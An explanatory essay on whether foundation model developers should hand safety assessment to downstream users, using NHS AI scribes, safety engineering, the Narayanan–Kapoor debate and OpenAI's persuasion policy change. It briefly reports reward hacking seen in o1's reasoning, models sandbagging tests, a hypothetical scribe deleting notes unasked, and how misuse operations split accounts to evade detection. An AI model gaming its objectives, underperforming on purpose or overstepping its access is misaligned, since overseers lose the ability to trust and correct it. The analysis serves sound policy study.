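# Should foundation model developers leave safety assessment to downstream users and concentrate on preventing misuse?

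## Who makes, deploys and uses a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or summarising documents. The company that trains it is the developer. Other firms build products on the model, and hospitals, banks and public offices use those products. People disagree about who should judge whether the products are safe enough to use. One proposal is that developers should leave safety assessment to downstream users, meaning the companies and people who build on the model or use the products, and concentrate on preventing misuse.

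The proposal has two parts. Developers would leave testing and judging safety to those who adapt, deploy or use the model. They would still work to prevent misuse by writing rules of use, watching for people who break them and cutting off those people's access. A company could adopt one part without the other, either by handing over assessment and doing little about misuse or by policing misuse strictly while still testing every model before release.

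### One product and the people who handle it

An ambient scribe is a tool that writes up medical consultations. It records the doctor and the patient, transcribes their speech, summarises the transcript and puts the summary into the patient's record. Some versions also draft referral letters or suggest next steps. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists the duties of the supplier and of the hospital that adopts one.

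The language model that writes the summary comes from a developer. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, lists the developer's contributions as the training data, the weights (the numbers that training produces), the alignment (further training that shapes how the model behaves) and the decision to release. The developer can change all of these and can test the model on many tasks. It does not know the hospital's note templates, the accents of its patients or whether its doctors read a draft before they sign it. How much the developer can see after release depends on how it released the model. If the software firm sends every request to the developer's servers, the developer can watch the traffic and cut off an account. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run it, and the developer may have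 no direct way to monitor its use. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws this distinction.

The software firm builds the product around the model. It writes the instructions sent to the model with each transcript, designs the note template, adds filters and connects the tool to the record system. It keeps the logs and can replay sample consultations to count the errors. The firm cannot inspect the weights of a closed model, so it relies on what the developer publishes. If the weights are open, it can inspect and retrain them, but it still needs the developer's account of how the model was made, which is often thin. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticises model cards, the documents that accompany published models, for focusing on performance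 rather than safety. It proposes a "safety card" that would record a model's ancestry, alignment history and safety tests. The firm must verify the safety of its own product under DCB0129, the clinical safety standard for suppliers in England, whatever the developer has disclosed.

The hospital decides which clinics use the tool, trains the staff and sets the rules for checking drafts. Under a companion standard, DCB0160, it writes its own safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the tool is acceptably safe there), keeps a log of hazards and monitors the tool in service, using data that it collects independently of the manufacturer. It can find out things that nobody further up the supply chain can, such as whether the tool copes with a regional dialect or with patients who have speech disorders. Although the hospital cannot see inside the model, NHS England's *Medical device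 regulation for ambient voice technology products* leaves health service organisations responsible for safe deployment.

Only the doctor sees both the patient and the draft note. NHS England wants users to review and approve each output before anyone acts on it, which amounts to testing the tool's safety one note at a time. This depends on doctors paying attention, and NHS England warns that they may rely too heavily on the tool. It also describes an easily missed error, in which the tool mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis.

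Such errors do get through. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England found scribes recording the wrong drug names and diagnoses, and that none of the 27 scribes in use is a regulated medical device. In one of these cases, a tool recorded that a patient had demyelination, a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, when the scan had found "null demyelination", meaning none (Digital Trends, *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*, citing the Guardian).

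A case in London shows how hard it can be to decide who is responsible for an error. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a patient who was invited to diabetic screening after Annie, a tool made by Anima Health, produced a summary that falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease and gave a hospital address that does not exist. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, from the newsletter rationals, gives the health service's explanation that a member of staff spotted problems in the draft but became distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. The health service called this human error, but the tool had also produced the false summary that the staff member failed to correct, so the error could be attributed to more than one party.

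Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete view of such a system. What each actor knows also goes out of date, because developers update weights and safety layers after release and deployers change the documents the tool draws on. The system a hospital tested one week may have changed by the next.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Partnership on AI notes a trend towards single companies that supply everything from computing power to the finished product. When a developer offers its own chatbot directly to the public, there is no software firm or hospital in between, so leaving safety assessment to downstream users would mean leaving it to the end user.

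### Assessing safety and preventing misuse

Safety assessment means testing and judging whether a model or product is likely to cause harm, and whether its safeguards are adequate. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) give a small example from one San Francisco hospital. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, each summarise 100 randomly chosen adult emergency visits, then checked every section of the summaries for faults, including inaccurate or invented statements. Both models are old now, but a hospital could repeat the exercise with a current one.

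Few researchers assess how a model's errors would affect patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies. All 30 tested a model on their own data, two tested it on data from other institutions or populations, and one analysed the risk to patients. Reported rates of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, so a hospital could not use them to estimate the error rate on its own wards.

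Usage-level misuse prevention covers measures that control who uses a model and how: usage rules, identity checks, monitoring, account bans and limited access. Suppose a developer monitors requests to its servers and closes an account that keeps asking for forged medical letters. Closing the account restricts that user, but it doesn't make the model any less likely to invent a diagnosis for a patient whose doctor follows the usage rules.

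Safety assessment and misuse prevention overlap in part, because a developer that wants to stop misuse has to test what its model would let a malicious person do. Partnership on AI accordingly treats "safety and misuse evaluations" as a single item. Read strictly, the proposal would have the developer give up these tests along with the rest of safety assessment, though a looser reading lets it keep the ones that help prevent misuse.

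### Three sources of harm

Harm can occur in several ways, and the proposal treats them differently. A person may misuse the model, as the forger does. The product may fail in ordinary use, as when a scribe confuses two similar drug names while everyone follows the rules. Or the model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. For example, a scribe with write access to the record system, assigned to clear a backlog of unfinished notes, might delete them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that dangerous capabilities can do harm through misuse, misalignment with human goals, or failures that no one intended.

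Of these, the proposal leaves only misuse with the developer. Downstream users take on the assessment of failure in ordinary use and of harmful action that nobody requested. Usage-level measures such as closing an abuser's account do not prevent unrequested action, because there is no abuser, so somebody has to find it by testing. A hospital can watch for it once the tool is installed, but the developer can look for it earlier. When OpenAI tested o1, a 2024 reasoning model, the testers read the model's written chain of thought and found instances of reward hacking, in which a model meets the measure of success by a route its designers did not intend. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, take this as initial evidence that such reasoning records help in judging safety, though they add that nobody knows how accurately the record reflects what the model is doing.

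The line between misuse and ordinary failure is also unclear. Partnership on AI separates misuse, which is deliberate, from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed action. NHS England describes a case close to reckless use, in which a doctor gives the scribe an instruction that inadvertently takes it beyond its intended purpose. If the scribe then suggests a diagnosis and is not a registered medical device, the supplier could call this a breach of the usage policy or a design fault. Under the proposal, who has to deal with the problem would depend on how it was classified.

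### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers, whose discipline underlies aircraft and medical-device approval, have long assessed systems in a stated setting. McDermid and colleagues, who work in this field at the University of York, explain that engineers start with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. The engineers trace the hazard back to failures that could cause it, such as a sticking valve or a broken resistor, and also work up from known component faults to their effects. They then add controls, for example a duplicate part, so that no single fault can cause the hazard. The resulting safety case holds for a specific application in a defined environment.

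Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Engineers sometimes analyse a component without knowing how it will be used, but the authors found this harder. One author advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit singly on the rear axle or at several wheels. Covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design.

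McDermid and colleagues call assessment in context downstream safety. They call developers' work on general models upstream safety. In this work, developers measure capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, mostly without considering a particular application, and add safeguards where a capability looks dangerous. The terms describe what someone assesses, and only loosely who does it, since a developer with its own medical product would have to do both.

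The gap in standards between the two is wide. Downstream engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, while developers' tests at the time showed attempts to break a model's safeguards succeeding in tens of per cent of cases. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the models were unacceptable. That depends on the use, they write, and the upstream frameworks mostly leave the use out. (Some writers go further and deny that safety is a property of a model at all.)

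Their main concern is traceability, the ability to follow evidence from one kind of assessment into the other. Ideally, the developer's tests would identify the model's general weaknesses, and downstream engineers would work out what each means in their setting. One such weakness is distributional shift, where a model is used in conditions unlike those of its training. For a self-driving car, the engineers would ask whether road signs differ between France and Germany in ways that lead to an unsafe path. For the scribe, the hospital might ask whether a model trained largely on American speech mishears British drug names. Without traceability, the hospital cannot trace an error to its cause, and the developer cannot tell how a weakness it has found would affect patients.

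Traceability also matters for faults that two components share. A software firm might use one model to draft notes and a second to check them. If both derive from the same foundation model, or learned from the same data, they may miss the same mistakes. The firm needs information from the developer to know whether the models are related in this way. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) finds the same gap in current practice, where evaluators examine either the foundation model or the finished application but overlook the components between them and how these interact. McDermid and colleagues present their remedy as a research programme. They think classical safety analysis, which is largely manual, is unworkable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI without new tools.

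### Who could do the assessing

The developer alone could be responsible. It would test the model for every use it could foresee, and the software firm and the hospital would rely on the result. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 AI risks. For nearly all of them, the experts rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible. They rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high, and users as moderately responsible at most. The experts were judging who should address each risk, which is a broader question than who should run the tests.

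The proposal would instead leave assessment entirely to downstream parties. This puts the judgement closer to people who know the ward and its patients. But the proposal doesn't specify which downstream party should do the assessment, and the software firm, the hospital and the doctor differ greatly in what they can test. The choice also affects who pays if there is a claim. NHS England warns that a claim may fall to the hospital if the supplier lacks sufficient insurance or does not accept full responsibility.

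A third arrangement gives developers and downstream companies different duties. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each party the assessment tasks for which it has the information, the capability or the opportunity to develop that capability. Downstream companies would use the developer's information, ask for more where they need it, and report serious faults back. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) likewise gives the developer the main role in safety and misuse evaluations, and gives a secondary role to firms that adapt the model or build applications. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing finished applications, offers its tests as a complement to the developer's own. Partnership on AI acknowledges that when duties are shared, each party may assume another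 has done the work.

Independent assessors could do part of the safety assessment under any of these arrangements. In older safety-critical industries, developers do much of the analysis themselves, and the scrutiny is generally more independent where the potential for harm is greater. McDermid and colleagues see merit in an adversarial approach for AI, in which the developer or deployer submits a safety case and a separate team submits a "risk case" against it. For AI scribes in England, by contrast, suppliers certify themselves for the national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. An outside assessor would also need access to the developer's model and to real consultations at the hospital, and granting it would pose some risk to security or to patients' privacy.

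## The argument that safety depends on the context of use

Safety engineers assess a component for a stated use in a known setting. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply the same thinking to AI models but go further. They argue that most questions about a model's safety have no answer until someone specifies the context. They think common approaches to safety can achieve only limited results because they concentrate on the model. Before release, companies spend heavily on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. Researchers try to repair the training that makes models refuse harmful requests, and policymakers look for an amount of computing power above which a model counts as risky.

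Their argument supports judging safety in context, but not leaving that judgement to downstream users alone. It also gives developers a smaller role in preventing misuse than the proposal does.

### The phishing email

A phishing email tricks its recipient into clicking a link or opening an attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might warn of an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask them to open a web page. Its text is the same as an ordinary work email's. Only the page is malicious, and the attacker has no reason to show it to the model.

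Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Whether a piece of text does harm often depends on facts outside the text, such as where a link leads.
2. The person misusing the model decides what information to give it, and can leave those facts out.
3. The model therefore has nothing to distinguish the attacker's request from an honest one.
4. It can only help both people or refuse both, and refusing to write emails for anyone would cost honest users, such as marketing staff, too much.
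5. So developers cannot prevent this kind of misuse by training models to refuse, and the main defences must lie outside the model.

The model that writes the phishing email is behaving as its developer intended, so the attacker does not need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's training. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may eventually fix jailbreaks. Doing so would not help against the phishing email.

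They make the same argument about biological weapons. Information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, they write, and the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions a terrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. Even a model that never wrote anything false would be useful for disinformation, because a propagandist could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts on social media did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

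*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) supports the second premise. Safety training teaches a model to respond according to how legitimate a request appears, but the only evidence of legitimacy is the request, which the user writes. Attackers can invent a respectable purpose or approach the forbidden subject gradually over many messages. The remedy in the paper's title, access control, fits the second half of the proposal because a developer that checks who its users are gains information that the request doesn't contain.

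### When refusing everyone is worthwhile

The fourth premise depends on how the costs compare, and a simple inequality shows how. Suppose a model receives many requests that it cannot tell apart. Let p be the share that come from malicious users, H the average harm that refusing one of those would prevent, and B the average benefit that an honest user would lose. Refusing them all is worthwhile when

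p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If one email request in 10,000 is malicious, refusing them all is justified only if the harm prevented by refusing the malicious request is nearly 10,000 times the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. That is implausible for routine emails, so the model should write them.

The inequality also accounts for the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. They want models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it and has no legitimate benefit, so B is zero. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person depicted has consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that restriction acceptable, but not a refusal to write any email at all.

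For biological weapons the outcome is less certain. If the internet already supplies everything a model would, H is small and refusal achieves little. If the model can help someone through the difficult laboratory work, H could be enormous, and refusing a narrow set of questions might be worthwhile even if nearly everyone who asks them is honest. A developer can also train a model to answer such questions in general terms, without operational detail. People who accept that context matters can therefore still disagree about biology, and testing what the model can do is one way to settle the disagreement.

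### What the authors recommend

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse should be placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also want assessments of a release to measure its marginal risk. They think closed models may have one advantage, because developers can review an account's history and suspend the account. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, however, they had no reliable evidence of how well this worked.

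They would keep red teaming but change its purpose. They write that asking whether people can misuse a model is pointless because the answer is always yes. Instead, testers should find out which new attacks the best models make possible, so that defenders have warning. For example, testers might check whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack, from searching social media profiles and writing the phishing email to taking over an account, stealing data and hiding the traces.

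They think outside organisations should lead this work because a developer has little reason to do it well. A developer that finds its model giving a dangerous answer can retrain it and avoid bad publicity. But if it finds that the model is useful for hacking in ways it can't prevent, it must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it knowingly, so it has a reason not to look. Their example is an OpenAI study that compared how much biological information people could find with a language model and with the internet alone. They say the study improved on earlier work but left open whether AI could help an attacker get a laboratory, equipment and reagents. They are also cautious about outside organisations, noting that a few groups in the effective altruism movement had funded much of the evidence on biological risk.

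### How far the essay supports the proposal

The essay gives a reason for transferring safety assessment to downstream users but doesn't specify how to divide the work. If safety depends on context, someone who knows the context has to help judge it, and for an ambient scribe that means the hospital. This doesn't imply that the developer should stop testing, because the argument concerns what the model can infer from a single request. The developer's testers aren't limited in this way. They can set up a simulated company network, give the model the tools an attacker would have and measure how far it gets.

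The essay also barely addresses the scribe's most common faults, because Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They expect the argument to apply less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking. They also set aside people's reliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense, and they cite an investigation in which most models often answered questions about elections wrongly. A scribe that confuses two drug names belongs with these cases, so a developer could not cite the essay to justify leaving such errors for hospitals to find.

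The word "downstream" can mislead when applied to misuse, because the essay's downstream defences belong to whoever receives the output, who may neither build on the model nor use it. An email provider that blocks a phishing message may have no contract with the developer and may not know that a model was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor do ask anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, but they say this won't be enough. Other people then have to pay for the remaining defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of that cost, since developers profit from the good uses, but they could not name a legal way to make developers pay.

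Their worry about incentives also applies to downstream firms. A software firm that sells AI scribes to hospitals has the same reason as the developer to avoid looking for faults it can't fix.

### Laptops, aeroplanes and drugs

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, makes a related argument in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025). He compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it. He says applications can be unsafe, and his examples of harmful ones include deepfake pornography, misinformation and potentially unsafe medical diagnoses. He would replace the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI" to remind people not to build harmful applications. Ng comes closer than Narayanan and Kapoor to the proposal that developers leave safety assessment to downstream users, because he places responsibility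 on the people who build and use applications. But he is writing about terminology and does not say who should test a model.

He also concedes that some things are unsafe because of how their makers built them. An aeroplane is unsafe if it is likely to crash even with an attentive and skilled pilot, and he says the same of cars, blenders and dialysis machines. A foundation model can be unsafe in the same way. Suppose a model invents a diagnosis in one summary out of 20, however carefully the software firm writes its instructions and whichever template the hospital chooses. A careful doctor may catch the error, but the fault is in the model, and every scribe built on it will have it too.

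Aeroplanes and drugs also show that a product's potential for misuse is no reason to skip testing it. A hijacker can turn an airliner into a weapon and people can abuse painkillers, yet regulators require evidence of safety before manufacturers sell either, without requiring proof that nobody could misuse it. A drug company has to show that its medicine is acceptably safe and effective for stated conditions at stated doses, so the test takes the context of use into account.

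The comparison is weaker for a model that people can use for almost anything, because no developer can test every use. McDermid and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem with the electric motor, which a carmaker might fit in several ways. A developer could still test the most common uses, such as summarising medical text, and tell its customers which uses it hasn't tested.

Carmakers must look beyond intended use and allow for "ordinary abuse", the foreseeable ways in which drivers mistreat a car, even where a law or contract forbids them, according to a paper on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Under the same principle, an AI developer could not treat every breach of its usage rules as someone else's responsibility. The paper gives the example of very long conversations with chatbots, which can weaken the effect of a model's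 safety training in ways its developer did not anticipate.

### When changing the model helps

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepting some of their points and rejecting others. By "sometimes a model property" he means that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model. At other times it makes more sense to change the system around the model or the setting in which people use it. He writes that choosing between these approaches takes skill and that a general rule against either is unhelpful.

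O'Keefe asks where a safety measure would work, which is easier to settle than where safety resides. The two sides are closer on this than the titles of their pieces suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that work on the model *alone* is unlikely to succeed, and they want models to refuse some requests. The two sides still disagree about how often changing the model is worthwhile.

Research since then suggests that safety work on the model itself is worthwhile more often than Narayanan and Kapoor's short list of exceptions implies. One method is to remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data. The model can then give less help to anyone, including an attacker who lies about his purpose. The Knight Institute paper finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but reports that such filtering may be highly effective against certain harms from open-weight models. Honest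 researchers lose the same help, so the method suits narrow subjects better than broad ones. Only the developer can filter the data, because it has to be done before training.

Filtering also has weaknesses. *Position* (2026), which proposes treating the control of a model's capabilities as a separate goal from alignment, divides the methods of control into controls on training data, changes to the trained model, and guardrails on inputs, outputs and actions after deployment. Each method fails in characteristic ways when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. This agrees with O'Keefe. It is a problem for any proposal that assigns safety to one end of the supply chain, because a software firm, for example, can add guardrails to a closed model but has no access to its training data.

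### Harm that no user intends

The phishing argument depends on the attacker hiding his purpose. But a model can also take a harmful action nobody requested, even when the user is honest and has supplied all the relevant context. The argument gives no reason why the developer could not have found or reduced the problem in that case.

Context still matters, since a scribe can delete unfinished notes only if the hospital and the software firm give it write access. But a tendency to ignore limits during long tasks can appear wherever people use the model, and the developer can look for it once on behalf of everyone. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its models had become worse at remembering instructions as tasks grew longer. It trained a model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, can pause the work, and alerts the user, who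 checks it and decides whether to continue.

A hospital that found the same fault could withdraw the tool or restrict its access. But it could not retrain a closed model, and other hospitals would remain exposed unless it reported the fault.

### Dividing the work by harm

The Knight Institute paper offers a more detailed plan than the proposal to leave all assessment to downstream users. It calls model evaluations necessary but insufficient, and recommends that risk assessment start with a harm to people and work back to its technical and human causes. Deployers would assess their own uses of AI without having to consider every risk the model might pose. That would suit the hospital, which could concentrate on wrong diagnoses and missed corrections and leave cyberattacks to others.

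The paper objects to letting either developers or deployers assess themselves. Companies have useful expertise and access, but they lack independence. They also tend to fit new duties into existing routines, which can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. The paper recommends that governments require companies to involve outside experts, or at least give them incentives to, and that those experts be paid.

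Efforts to prevent nonconsensual sexual images show how safety work might be divided. Firms that assemble training datasets can remove known images before developers receive the data, which protects every model trained on it. They can identify many of these images through databases such as StopNCII, whose operators work directly with victims. Model developers can test whether their models produce new sexual images of real people and filter the output. Payment companies can refuse to serve sites that sell such images, and in the United States the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove them when a victim gives notice. No single party could do all of this work, and several of these parties neither build models nor use them.

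### What more capable models change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and again argued for defences outside the model. They said that alignment reduces harmful and biased outputs and slows down casual attackers. They rejected the idea of giving a system more access to information so that it could judge its user's intent better, because this would break the security rule of giving a program only the access it needs and would expose personal data to theft.

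The first premise still holds for more capable models, since a phishing email will still read like ordinary correspondence. The second, that the attacker can withhold the context, is weaker for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. If one agent builds the fake web page, writes the email and collects the stolen passwords, the evidence of malice is all in its own work, so detecting it requires no extra access to the user's private data. An attacker can split the job among several accounts or models, but this takes effort and gives a developer that monitors usage more to find.

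Greater capability also increases the harm that a successful attack could do, which changes the balance between helping and refusing. Kapoor and Narayanan have moved a little on this. In May 2026 they replied to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), by the journalist Derek Thompson. By their account, Thompson had argued that AI can pose dangers that even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), still favors resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. They point out that defenders have long used automated tools that find software flaws faster than any person, and that those tools are free to everyone. But they concede that AI may upset the balance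 between attackers and defenders, as the first internet worms did, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

The authors still doubt that restrictions can last, because they put open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, but they see a use for those months. They describe voluntary pre-deployment evaluations, which the US government was then rumoured to be planning, as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare if done well. This builds on their 2024 recommendation that red teaming should provide early warning, and it conflicts with a strict reading of the proposal. A warning is most useful before release, when only the developer has the model, so the developer must either run the tests or let outsiders run them.

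Resilience also depends on organisations that are short of money and skills. For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials and tracking access to dangerous substances, which would fall to suppliers and public agencies. For cyberattacks, they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government bodies are poorly defended, and they want AI-assisted red teaming extended to those that cannot do it themselves. A hospital that needs help testing its own network may also need help assessing the model in its AI scribe.

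## OpenAI's move of persuasion from risk testing to usage rules

In April 2025 OpenAI changed how it handles persuasion, the risk that people use a model to shift others' beliefs or behaviour, for instance with propaganda before an election. Its policy had been to grade how persuasive its models were before releasing them. After the change, it relied on rules for the model, restrictions on customers and investigations of abuse. This comes close to the proposal that developers concentrate on preventing misuse, but it doesn't leave safety assessment to downstream users, because the new policy didn't require companies that build on OpenAI's models to take over the tests.

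### How the first framework graded persuasion

OpenAI (2023) set out the original scheme in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. It tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The reason for including persuasion was cost. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. The framework defined four levels:

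- **Low:** the model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** it matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- **High:** it matches a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election.
- **Critical:** it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

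OpenAI planned to grade each model's risk twice, first without safeguards and then with them. The first grade would also cover versions given extra training for the misuse in question. OpenAI could release a model only if its second grade was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that grade was high or lower.

OpenAI called these levels speculative, and the scale has a wide gap in the middle. Professional campaigners and fundraisers are more persuasive than an ordinary person, but few of them could sway a whole country.

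### What changed on 15 April 2025

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the second version. Under the new text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
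3. **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI also created a list of research categories for risks that do not yet meet them but need more work, such as nuclear threats and models that deliberately underperform in tests. It left persuasion off both lists.

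OpenAI says persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples are C2PA, a coalition that sets a technical standard for recording where media came from, and state laws on labelling AI content. OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. The third and fifth are the most likely, since propaganda seldom kills thousands of people and usually works slowly enough for others to respond.

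OpenAI replaced the grading with three measures. The Model Spec, a document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including covert influence operations. Only the Model Spec governs the model itself rather than its users, but as with the phishing email, a model asked for an opinion piece cannot verify whether the named author exists.

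The *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing persuasion before release. In the framework itself, however, OpenAI says it will "continue to study" its models' persuasive capabilities, including their effect on emotional well-being. OpenAI may therefore still run persuasion tests, but the framework does not require it to finish them before a release or to act on the results.

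OpenAI could have kept persuasion on its list of tracked risks and still released a persuasive model. The second version allows the release of a model with High capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it names usage monitoring as one possible safeguard. For tracked risks, OpenAI must also choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works, set a standard for it and write up the evidence. After removing persuasion from the list, OpenAI kept the monitoring but no longer had to show that it works.

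### From a rule to a ban

Preventing misuse at the usage level starts with a rule, such as OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. The ban makes the limit clear to honest customers and gives OpenAI a contractual reason to close an account, but it has no effect on someone who intends to break it until OpenAI notices.

To notice misuse, OpenAI needs to log each account's requests and use programs called classifiers to search for suspicious ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on frontier models, lists other ways to learn of a safety incident, including reports from users, staff, regulators and the press. These can expose an operation whose requests all look harmless.

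A human investigator reviews the account and can compare its conversations with what has appeared in public, which can supply context the model lacked. For example, a request to polish an article about a war seems unremarkable until the article appears under the name of a journalist who doesn't exist. If the investigator concludes that the user broke the rules, OpenAI bans the account, and it may publish a report so that newspapers and social media companies can look for the same methods.

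OpenAI's framework says monitoring should catch malicious users before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm. A ban after that point may still prevent a repeat, but it can't withdraw an article that people have already read.

### How much one suspicious request shows

An invented example shows why detection is difficult. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is malicious, and that a malicious account is twice as likely as an honest one to send a request that the classifier marks as suspicious. Before any requests arrive, the odds that a given account is malicious are 1 to 999. Each marked request doubles the odds, as long as the requests are independent of one another. After n marked requests,

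probability that the account is malicious = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 999).

After one request, the probability that an account is malicious is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. If OpenAI banned every account at that point, it would close about 500 honest accounts for each malicious one. The probability rises to 1,024/2,023, or about 51%, after ten requests and passes 99% after 17. An investigator who follows one account over many requests can therefore become fairly sure that it is malicious.

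A malicious user can defeat this by spreading requests across accounts. If an operation sends its ten requests from ten accounts, the probability that each account is malicious stays at 0.2%. With five requests from each account, the probability rises only to 3.1%, and OpenAI would still close about 31 honest accounts for each malicious one. Investigators can respond by linking accounts that, for example, share a payment card or repeat the same odd phrase, and counting their requests together. OpenAI's reports describe clusters of accounts. But if the operation divides its work between ChatGPT and another company's model, neither developer has all the evidence.

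The example also generously assumes that requests are independent and that malicious accounts clearly differ from honest ones. Requests are often related, as when a historian of propaganda sends ten suspicious requests for one innocent reason. A malicious account may also behave almost like an honest one. If it is only 1.1 times as likely to send a marked request, the investigator needs 73 marked requests before the account is more likely malicious than not.

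### What OpenAI's threat reports show

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In October 2026 it described two more, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European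 Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

The operators also ran a fake think tank. Local researchers worked for it, apparently without knowing who was behind it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they wrote much of its published material. OpenAI rated the operation in the second-highest category of a scale that researchers use to measure the reach of influence operations, and it had never rated one that high before.

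This case supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring over testing. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and the campaign's reach came from deceiving schools and getting into the news. OpenAI would have learned little about this from testing how well the model could change someone's mind. KJZZ also reports that, according to OpenAI's analysis, campaigns that placed false stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

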